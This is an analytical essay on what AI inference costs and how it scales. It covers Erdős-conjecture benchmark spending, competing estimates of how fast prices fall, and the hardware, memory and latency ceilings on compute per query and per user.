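*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on such problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems in his catalogue still open in August 2026. He required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in the language of the proof checker Lean.

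Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 per attempt and a 3 per cent success rate, a solution costs about $10,000.

Astra also solved a third conjecture, for $405, because an accounting problem let it spend more than planned. OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's prices, so the software calculated costs using those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom left the third solution out of the official score. They also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups.

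| Spending on Astra | Total cost | Conjectures solved | Average cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $300 per conjecture | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| Up to about $550 per conjecture | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

Spending eleven times as much raised the score from 2.9 to 7.4 per cent, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate held, a solution would have to be worth around $180,000 to justify the final average of about $3,200 per conjecture, according to the formula at the start of this section. The rate is very uncertain, though, because it is based on three extra solutions, and the further attempts did not follow a fixed procedure. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget.

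Results for individual problems also differed widely from the averages. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, for as little as $47, and proved problem 126 in all four, for $154 to $249. It solved problem 1, which Erdős had posed by 1931, in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384. It solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, for $363 and $617 respectively. It made a total of 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none of them.

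So $10,000 is the price of a solution to some problem on the list. A buyer who wants a particular problem solved might pay $50, or might spend any amount and get nothing. If every attempt on those 56 problems had the same chance of success, then after 172 failures in a row that chance is probably no higher than 1.7 per cent. At the overall average of roughly $1,100 per attempt, a solution would then cost at least $60,000.

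The results show a small threshold effect. Every successful attempt on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped it early. But the most expensive solution cost less than five times that limit. Nobody can tell from these data whether a $100,000 attempt would solve a problem that Astra can't solve for $1,000, because the extra money went mostly into more attempts on more problems.

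The costs include translating each argument into Lean, which can be a large project. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance result, whose proof takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. Astra may have found correct arguments for other problems but been unable to formalise them within its budget.

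Even at $44,000 per solution, Astra compares well with people on cost for the problems it can solve. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that buys about 300 hours, or less than two months of full-time work, while mathematicians had given most of these conjectures a great deal of attention over several decades. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, since it could build on everything they had published.

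The set is already easier than it was. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Those proofs could reflect a better model, a larger budget per problem or both, so they can't be used to extend the cost curve.

### From one cent to a million dollars

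Documented examples now cover most of the range between a chat answer and a major research project. At a round price of $10 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token chat answer costs 1 cent. Epoch AI allows a million output tokens per attempt in its tests on another collection of unsolved problems, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026). An attempt that used all of them would cost $10. The table gives one example for each order of magnitude.

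| Budget | Example | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | One attempt by DeepSeek's 2024 model to repair a software fault | $0.007 | Brown and colleagues |
| 10 cents | The same task with GPT-4o | $0.13 | Brown and colleagues |
| $1 | A question from Humanity's Last Exam, with the usual 64,000 tokens | up to $0.64 at $10 per million | McFadyen and colleagues |
| $10 | One attempt at an unsolved problem, with a million output tokens | $10 at $10 per million | Epoch AI |
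| $100 | Astra's proof of Erdős problem 126 | $154 to $249 | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| $1,000 | Astra's more expensive disproof of Erdős problem 1 | $1,384 | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| $10,000 | A five-day attempt to speed up NanoGPT, including GPU time | up to $10,000 | METR |
| $100,000 | All of Epoch AI's attempts at the 68 Erdős conjectures | over $220,000 | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| $1 million | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | $1 million prize | Clay Mathematics Institute |

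Each budget up to $1,384 pays for inference on a single attempt, so spending on one query has already risen about five orders of magnitude above a chat answer. Training compute grew by the same factor from GPT-2 to Grok 4. The comparison is loose, because a dollar buys different amounts of compute from different models and prices fall every year. The $10,000 run spent most of its money on experiments, and the $220,000 covered about 200 separate attempts. The million dollars is a prize for the answer, and nobody has shown that spending that much on inference would produce it.

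The formula gives a rough idea of who could use the highest budgets. If a tenfold increase in spending adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, a budget of $10,000 requires an answer worth about $230,000, and a budget of $1 million requires one worth about $23 million. The Riemann prize would justify a budget of only $43,000. A successful drug can easily be worth more than $23 million to its owner, and so can a small efficiency gain to a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

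Most questions are worth far less. Someone who would pay 23 cents for a better recipe has no reason to buy more than a cent of inference, and spending $1 on the question wastes most of the money even if the answer is excellent. The economic argument is sound for everyday queries like this one, and their compute budgets can grow only as far as falling prices allow.

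## Falling prices and whether the burden lasts

Someone who never pays more than a cent for an answer still gets better answers as prices fall. Researchers' estimates of how fast prices fall range from less than twofold to more than seventyfold a year, partly because they mix up four prices: the price of a computation, of a token, of a fixed level of performance, and of the best result available.

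### Four prices

The price per FLOP depends on chips, electricity and data centres, and it falls slowly. In his Forethought essay on log-x charts, Ord used an estimate of 1.4-fold a year. A comparison in Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) implies about 1.5-fold. The price can also rise. The newsletter The Signal (2026) relays an August 2026 report from server makers that Nvidia's newest systems would cost roughly 17 per cent more.

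The price per token is the price per FLOP times the number of FLOPs per token, plus the seller's margin. Smaller models need fewer FLOPs per token, and better serving methods also lower the cost. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

Sellers seldom change the price of a model already on the market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the list prices of existing models fell only about 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the average list price of the models on sale rose by about as much. Customers can still pay less by switching models. Data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, show that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September (Fortune, 2026). Some of that drop probably came from switching, since the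 share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53 to 45 per cent between early August and September.

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance. It depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token, so it also falls when models learn to reason more briefly. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude Sonnet 4 much less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Modest improvements in hardware, model size and token use multiply together. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and a distilled model matches the old one at half the size and with a third of the tokens, the same result costs 8.4 times less.

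The price of the best available result, by contrast, has been rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, up from $3.14 for its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol cost about a third as much as Fable 5.1 and scored 61 to its 66.

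### The same result for less money

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million for a similar score. Each of its tokens cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI gave this example in its reply to Ord about the cost of long outputs, and estimated that prices generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It also pointed out that Ord's hourly costs came only from models that were the best available at release, so his figures couldn't show how much cheaper the same work later became. At Epoch AI's rate, the $350 an hour that o3 cost at its limit would fall below the human rate of $120 in six to eight months.

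Gundlach and colleagues found the same range of 5- to 10-fold a year for benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software. They then looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition between sellers, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining price decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

The newest estimate is from Roodman and Bye, who tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell by 47 per cent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. Prices fell more slowly for puzzles based on games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. In their most striking example, a score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question with o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the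 smaller o3-mini that day and o3 itself in April. Either the model or the interval is therefore wrong, though the fall is very large in both cases.

For each score on Artificial Analysis's index, Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the whole index with the cheapest model that exceeded that score. The median decline in cost was 73-fold a year. When scores with more precise trends were given more weight, the decline was 32,000-fold, mostly because of one trend line that began with o1, an unusually expensive model. Without that line, the weighted figure was 27-fold.

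Zhu's estimate is by far the lowest. It comes from a quality-adjusted price index, a method that economists also use for computers. Zhu gave each of 782 models a single capability score based on 64 benchmarks, then fitted list prices per token with

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ

where β measures how much more a more capable model costs and δ is a separate number for each month. The changes in δ show how the price of constant capability moves. It fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold, with an error range of 10 to 59 per cent.

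| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | List price per token at constant quality | 1.7× | 9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed benchmark score | 5–10× | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of a fixed level of ability, as a rough estimate | 5–10× | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of fixed scores on five benchmarks | 13× | 1.8 years |
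| Ruiloba Portilla | Lowest cost of fixed scores on one combined index | 73× | 1.1 years |

### Why the estimates differ

Zhu's index leaves out savings from shorter reasoning because it tracks the price per token. In the FrontierMath example, it would have recorded two expensive models with a large difference in quality, while the buyer saw a threefold saving. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't establish whether it had risen or fallen. All the token counts came from one set of measurements in July or August 2026, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so the result can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

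In Zhu's data, using the lowest price instead of an average over all models made little difference, though one might also expect the lowest price to fall faster. The lowest price per token fell 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those in the top quarter.

The choice of dates matters more, because new models lower Zhu's index in steps. Half of the total change came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when small versions of GPT-5 did. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Starting it one month later lowers the annual fall from 40 to 35 per cent. Extending it to August 2026 raises the annual fall to 52 per cent, though Zhu had to take that month's prices from a different source.

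How recently AI first reached a score also affects the estimate. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Estimates based on the newest abilities will therefore show much faster declines than those based on older ones. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

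In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to exclude such premiums by studying open models, which any company can run and which should sell for close to what they cost to serve. Prices at a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell about 12-fold a year for the cheapest open models. A regression that included more expensive open models gave a decline of only 3- to 4-fold a year. They concluded that competition probably explains much of the 100- to 1,000-fold declines reported for the whole market. Input prices also fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so the price of long reasoning, which is output, fell less than the price of processing long documents.

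Finally, a model can become good at a benchmark without becoming equally good at the work the benchmark represents. Epoch AI suspects that small distilled models do disproportionately well on tests, which is partly why it no longer regards its earlier estimate that prices fall 9- to 900-fold a year as good evidence. Zhu found that six of the benchmarks linking older models to newer ones showed patterns consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models, but under one treatment of measurement error it cut the estimated annual price decline from 59 to 32 per cent. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Epoch AI's researchers also considered this problem and concluded that it couldn't explain the whole decline they found.

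### A forecast that failed

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people but were very hard for early language models. In one of its first results, o3 scored 88 per cent with a very high compute budget, at about $3,000 per task. An untrained person would solve the same task for about $3.

In January 2025 Ord estimated how long this thousandfold gap would take to close. He multiplied a threefold annual gain from better algorithms by the 1.4-fold annual fall in the price of computation, which gives about fourfold a year. At that rate the gap would close in about five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024. His best guess was that AI systems would beat 88 per cent at human-level cost in less than six years, and he described o3's result as a glimpse of what the same money should buy in 2030.

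Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, available by March 2026, scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per task, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The cost had fallen almost 6,000-fold in about 14 months, whereas Ord's rate predicted a fivefold fall. The fall is even larger if measured from the later, upwardly revised cost of o3's result.

Ord's estimate of algorithmic progress came from training, and he warned that inference might improve at a different rate. But his method also missed how quickly a better model can replace a large amount of inference when the returns to inference are poor. If each tenfold increase in compute adds b points, and a new model scores g points higher at the same cost, the price of the old score falls by a factor of

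10^(g/b)

In the chart of o3's results, the model scored 88 per cent, and a version that used about a hundredth of the compute scored 76 per cent. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added roughly 6 points. At that rate, a new model that scored just 12 points higher at the lower budget would reach 88 per cent for about a hundredth of the price. If each tenfold increase had added 25 points instead, the same improvement would have cut the price only to about a third.

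This accounts for a factor of 100 out of almost 6,000. The remaining factor of about 60 is still twelve times the factor implied by Ord's rate. The formula also suggests a second reason why the price of new scores falls fastest. The first model to reach a score often does so on the flat part of its curve, where the last few points take a lot of compute, and its successor can avoid using most of that compute.

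Training on the benchmark makes the size of the price fall uncertain. Without OpenAI's tuning, o3 would presumably have needed even more compute to reach 88 per cent, and the fall since then would be larger. But developers of later models may also have trained them on similar puzzles, in which case part of the saving applies only to such puzzles and not to other reasoning. No outsider knows how much of this training Gemini 3.1 Pro received.

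Ord's forecast was also too pessimistic on other tests. At fourfold a year, the cost of a 75 per cent score on GPQA Diamond would have fallen eightfold in 18 months, but Roodman and Bye estimate that it fell 725-fold. Ord's rate was reasonable for mature abilities, since it is close to the 4.7-fold rate they found for scores AI had first reached two years earlier, but he applied it to an ability that had only just appeared.

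### What a constant budget buys

For the same spending per query, falling prices improve quality much faster than they increase computation. The number of operations a dollar buys grows 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year, so it takes six or seven years to grow tenfold. Most of the improvement for the buyer comes from models that need less computation to do the same thing.

For a fixed task, the saving is just as useful. Epoch AI imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to do it. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A task that looks absurdly expensive today can soon become routine, as happened with o3's puzzles. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* argues that these two trends make it harder to evaluate and prepare for what AI will soon be able to do. A test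 with a small budget can miss abilities that heavy spending already reveals and that many people will soon be able to afford.

A buyer who always wants the best result doesn't get this relief, because its price keeps rising. Suppose the price of the best result grows by a factor h each year, and the price of any fixed result falls by a factor f. A buyer who can afford the best model today and never raises the budget then advances at

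ln f / (ln f + ln h)

of the frontier's speed. If both factors are 7, the buyer moves half as fast as the frontier. At the ends of the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues report, the speed is between 36 and 68 per cent, which puts the buyer one to two years behind after three years. The very fast early declines that Roodman and Bye found would shorten this delay.

Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in the year to September 2026 as capable models became cheaper. Prices per token fell by a much smaller factor, so customers' total spending must have grown even though each result cost less.

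### Why the declines could slow

Competition can remove a seller's profit margin only once. Gundlach and colleagues saw signs in mid-2025 that prices across all models were starting to fall more slowly, closer to the rate for open models, as one would expect if margins were running out. Prices might have to rise if companies are selling inference below cost to win customers. Zhu notes that subsidies and strategic pricing may have left list prices far from costs.

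Shrinking the models also has a limit, and Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models already seem more brittle. Reasoning can't keep getting shorter forever either, since a long program still takes many tokens to write and each test uses additional tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues expect further improvements from distillation, lower-precision arithmetic and models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They also mention designs that generate many tokens at once. According to The Signal, on the day Nvidia's price rise was reported, OpenAI announced an 82 per cent reduction in the cost of each completed task on a new version of TerminalBench. That is the company's own figure, but a saving of that size far outweighs a 17 per cent increase in hardware prices.

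If such software gains ran out, only the price per FLOP would keep falling. At the current rate of decline, a result that costs $50,000 today would take 11 to 14 years to fall to $500, instead of two or three.

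## Ceilings set by chips, memory and time

Even a buyer with unlimited money needs chips to run the computation and has to wait for it to finish. These limits leave room to increase the compute used for a single query by many more orders of magnitude, but very little room to increase the average across all queries.

### A query as large as a training run

Training the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 30 billion times as much compute as it uses for a 1,000-token answer (a gap of 10.5 OOMs). To use that much compute on a single query, the model would have to generate 30 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. The documented attempts on single problems use up to about five OOMs more compute than a chat answer, so this query would exceed them by more than five OOMs.

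The hardware for such a query already exists. Epoch AI estimated that around September 2025, OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. If OpenAI had stopped serving everyone else, those chips could have finished the query in about 14 hours. A query that used as much compute as Grok 4's training run would have taken them 50 days.

At $10 per million tokens, 30 trillion tokens would cost $300 million. Training the model would cost only about $5 million, assuming the same chip speed and rental prices as the earlier estimates for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the difference is the seller's margin, and the rest is because chips generate text much less efficiently than they train on it. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips achieved 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed when serving users.

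The same arithmetic gives an outer limit. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected the world's AI chips to equal 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. If all of them worked on one query for a year as efficiently as OpenAI's did, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 15.6 OOMs more than the 1,000-token answer takes. The forecast assumed 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's total, but Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the true stock may be larger. Even three times as many chips would raise the limit by only half an OOM.

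### How much one chain can do before a deadline

A model can't start generating a token until it has finished the previous one, because each token is part of the input for the next. More chips can run more chains of thought at once, but beyond a certain point they can't make a single chain finish sooner.

At 100 tokens a second, a single chain produces 8.6 million tokens a day and about 3 billion a year. The table shows how many tokens one chain could produce before various deadlines, and how many chains would have to run in parallel to produce 30 trillion tokens in the same time.

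| Deadline | Tokens in one chain | OOMs above 1,000 tokens | Chains needed for 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 360,000 | 2.6 | 83 million |
| 1 day | 8.6 million | 3.9 | 3.5 million |
| 30 days | 259 million | 5.4 | 116,000 |
| 1 year | 3.2 billion | 6.5 | 9,500 |

Even with a year of running time, the last four of the 10.5 orders of magnitude have to come from parallel chains, which for some tasks are a poor substitute for one long chain.

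Speed also limits how much anyone can spend on a single chain. At 100 tokens per second and $10 per million tokens, a chain's output costs $86 a day, or about $32,000 a year. A buyer who wants to spend $1 million on an answer due next month must run hundreds of chains or choose a much more expensive model. Agents cost more because the buyer also pays for them to reread their earlier work.

FrontierMath Erdős limited each attempt to $300 and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), GPT-5.5 produces 30 to 35 tokens a second and costs about $30 per million output tokens. At that rate, one chain running for the full 72 hours would produce at most about $270 worth of output, just under the $300 limit.

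Agents face two further delays. The first is waiting for tools to run. In a coding benchmark from Artificial Analysis, half of the simulated tool calls take a second or more, according to Nvidia. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second and makes a one-second call after every 100 tokens spends half its time waiting. Laboratory experiments or long training runs would slow it down far more. The second delay comes from limited context. Some current models accept up to a million tokens, which a chain at 100 tokens a second fills in less than three hours. A chain that ran for a year would have to summarise its work and continue from the summary thousands of times.

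### What sets the speed

To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. When the chip serves a single user, moving the parameters takes longer than the arithmetic.

Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Stored at four bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. At that rate, each user could get about 1,150 tokens a second.

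Real racks are much slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs and found that chips reached only about 30 per cent of their stated memory bandwidth and lost 5 milliseconds per token to fixed delays, such as communication between chips. At that bandwidth, reading the parameters takes 2.9 milliseconds, and the fixed delays bring the whole step to about 7.9 milliseconds, which allows 127 tokens a second. A rack with only one user could skip the inactive parameters, but the fixed delays alone would limit it to 200 tokens a second.

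Speculative decoding partly overcomes this limit by letting the large model check several drafted tokens in one step. Epoch AI estimates that this gives about a threefold speedup for a fixed number of users, which would bring a lightly loaded rack to several hundred tokens a second. Hardware built for inference can also help. In OpenAI's own tests, its Jalapeño chip responded 1.7 to 3.6 times faster than rival chips, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI says its Jalapeno AI chip delivers faster responses than rivals*. OpenAI plans to deploy only small volumes of the chip by the end of 2026. Even a 3.6-fold speedup would let a chain do only about half an order of magnitude more work before a given deadline.

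Most customers get much less speed than the hardware allows. In Epoch AI's spot checks, leading models produced between 30 and 60 tokens a second. Operators accept this because serving many users together is cheaper. Once the chips read a parameter, they can use it to calculate the next token for every user in the batch, so adding users raises the rack's total output until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. In Epoch AI's idealised model, before speculative decoding, that happens at about 870 users per rack when each request has 8,000 tokens of input. Beyond that point, more users slow everyone down without raising total output.

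An operator could run one urgent query faster by putting fewer users on the same rack, but would then sell fewer tokens from that hardware. A very large query with a tight deadline therefore costs more per token than the same query with a loose deadline.

### Why long contexts use up capacity

Users can share the parameters, but each user's text needs its own space in memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token in the context so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at each step. These stored results are called the KV cache (for "keys and values"). For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000.

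The chips must read the whole cache again for each new token. With 8,000-token contexts, the caches of about 1,800 users add up to as much data as the parameters, but with 128,000-token contexts it takes only about 110 users. Memory capacity also limits how many contexts fit. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes, which leaves room for some 46,000 of the shorter contexts but only 2,900 of the longer ones. Kimi's design compresses the cache considerably, so the rack would hold fewer contexts for a similar model without that feature.

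Longer inputs also take more arithmetic, so the number of users at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck falls from about 870 to 130 when the input grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens.

Epoch AI combined these effects to estimate how many output tokens a second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If every request produced 1,000 output tokens, the totals were:

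| Input per request | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Making the input 16 times longer reduces capacity 40-fold, so counting only output tokens underestimates how much of the world's capacity a long agent run uses.

The last figure is probably too low for agents, since Epoch AI assumes that the chips must process all the text in each request from scratch. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens are cached text that the model has already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* adds that the reused share approaches 100 per cent as a session grows, provided the operator has enough storage for the cache.

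Reusing the cache saves arithmetic, but the cached data must stay in memory while the agent works. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, was already scarce in 2026. It accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to worsen in 2027 and 2028.

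### How many agents the chips can run

Memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so memory shipments can be used to estimate future capacity. Epoch AI's Jason Li took the high-bandwidth memory due to ship from 2025 to 2027, worked out how many GB300 chips it could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. He counted one continuously running session of a model as an agent. He estimated that the chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents using the best models of October 2026.

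One very large query would use only a small part of this. Producing 30 trillion tokens in a month would take about 330,000 agents working in parallel at 35 tokens a second each, which is between 0.2 and 1 per cent of the total.

Shared equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, the same capacity would provide only one agent for every 48 to 250 people, or 6 to 30 minutes of agent time per person per day. Someone who asked ten questions a day would get between 35 seconds and 3 minutes for each, or roughly 1,200 to 6,300 tokens. Many people already use more than that on a single hard question, which is possible only because most people use much less.

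These figures also assume that every chip serves users as soon as it ships. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, warn that data centre construction could delay the hardware. Their revenue estimate assumes that only 20 per cent of the compute serves paying customers. At that share, each person would get between one and six minutes a day.

The same hardware could run far more agents with a smaller model. Li and Bye calculate that it could run about 1.9 billion using the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which amounts to between five and six hours of agent time per person per day. An operator can therefore give everyone far longer chains of thought by choosing a smaller model, though this doesn't increase the compute available to each person.

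### The limit on the average

The average budget follows from a simple division:

average budget = total capacity × share used for serving / number of queries

OpenAI's inference chips provided about 10²⁵ FLOP a day in late 2025, and ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day. Epoch AI assumed that use through OpenAI's programming interface added another quarter to that. This works out to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per message, enough for 10,000 tokens from the hypothetical model.

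If OpenAI had set aside 1 per cent of this capacity for unusually large queries, all other budgets would have fallen by 1 per cent.

| Size of a large query compared with the average | How many 1 per cent of capacity allows |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 50,000 a day |
| 1 million times | 50 a day |
| 1 billion times | one every 20 days |
| 3 billion times (the hypothetical training run) | one every 60 days |

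A developer could also raise the average by moving chips from research and training to serving. In 2025, OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its compute for inference, so moving the rest to inference would have raised the average 2.3-fold. The gain would be larger at Anthropic, where serving customers took at most 27 per cent of compute spending in early 2026. But a developer can do this only once, and it would have to stop developing new models.

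Renting more chips can help for longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Since the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow faster than the total for a few years as they take a larger share of it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

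Even fourfold growth in compute may not raise the average compute per message, because use can grow faster. ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold over the same period and the share used for serving stayed the same, the compute available per message fell by about 30 per cent. Reasoning models were also making some answers far longer, so OpenAI must have used less compute on other answers, found spare capacity or moved chips from other work.

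### How fast capacity is growing

Estimates of how fast the world's inference capacity is growing depend on what is measured. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the chips' combined peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold.

The second figure comes from an Epoch AI index that covers memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) says a GB300 rates eight times as high as an H200, from the previous generation. Nvidia's newest chips made up about 73 per cent of the world's capacity on this index but only half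 of its peak arithmetic capacity. However, the index measures potential, and the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output when Epoch AI tested the index on the model Kimi K3.

That growth rate is unlikely to last. According to the same report, Epoch AI expects the next step, from Nvidia's GB300 to its Vera Rubin chips, to bring only about a 2.2-fold gain per chip. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 also added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow towards it, close to the 3.4-fold a year that Epoch AI projected in May for a fixed model and context length.

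The table shows how long the average budget would take to rise tenfold in compute, depending on the growth of capacity and of queries.

| Annual growth in capacity | Number of queries constant | Queries double each year | Queries triple each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6× | 2.4 years | 8.8 years | never |
| 3.4× | 1.9 years | 4.3 years | 18 years |
| 4.6× | 1.5 years | 2.8 years | 5.4 years |

Few signs suggest that use will grow that slowly. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that Google's token counts and an estimate for all providers were both growing about tenfold a year. It estimated that demand could reach 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. At the end of 2025, the newest Nvidia chips could have met even the higher figure with short or medium contexts, but might have fallen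 well short with 128,000-token contexts.

If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. Even if supply started at five times demand, such as 20 billion tokens against 4 billion, demand would catch up in about 18 months. Epoch AI therefore thinks a compute crunch is likely near, if it hasn't already begun, and points out that Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at peak hours.

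The tenfold figure is less reliable than the supply estimate. Token counts mix input with output and large models with small ones, and some of the growth comes from agents rereading cached text. On OpenRouter, agents' token use grew 14-fold between February and August 2026, while direct human use grew 2.8-fold, and cached tokens accounted for nearly all of the difference. Demand also depends on price, so a shortage would raise prices until some customers used less.

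Epoch AI expects customers with the most valuable work, such as coding, to keep paying for the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Small models are improving quickly, so the average user could still get better answers. But the extra computation would go to the highest bidders, whose compute budgets could grow by several orders of magnitude while the average user's hardly changed.
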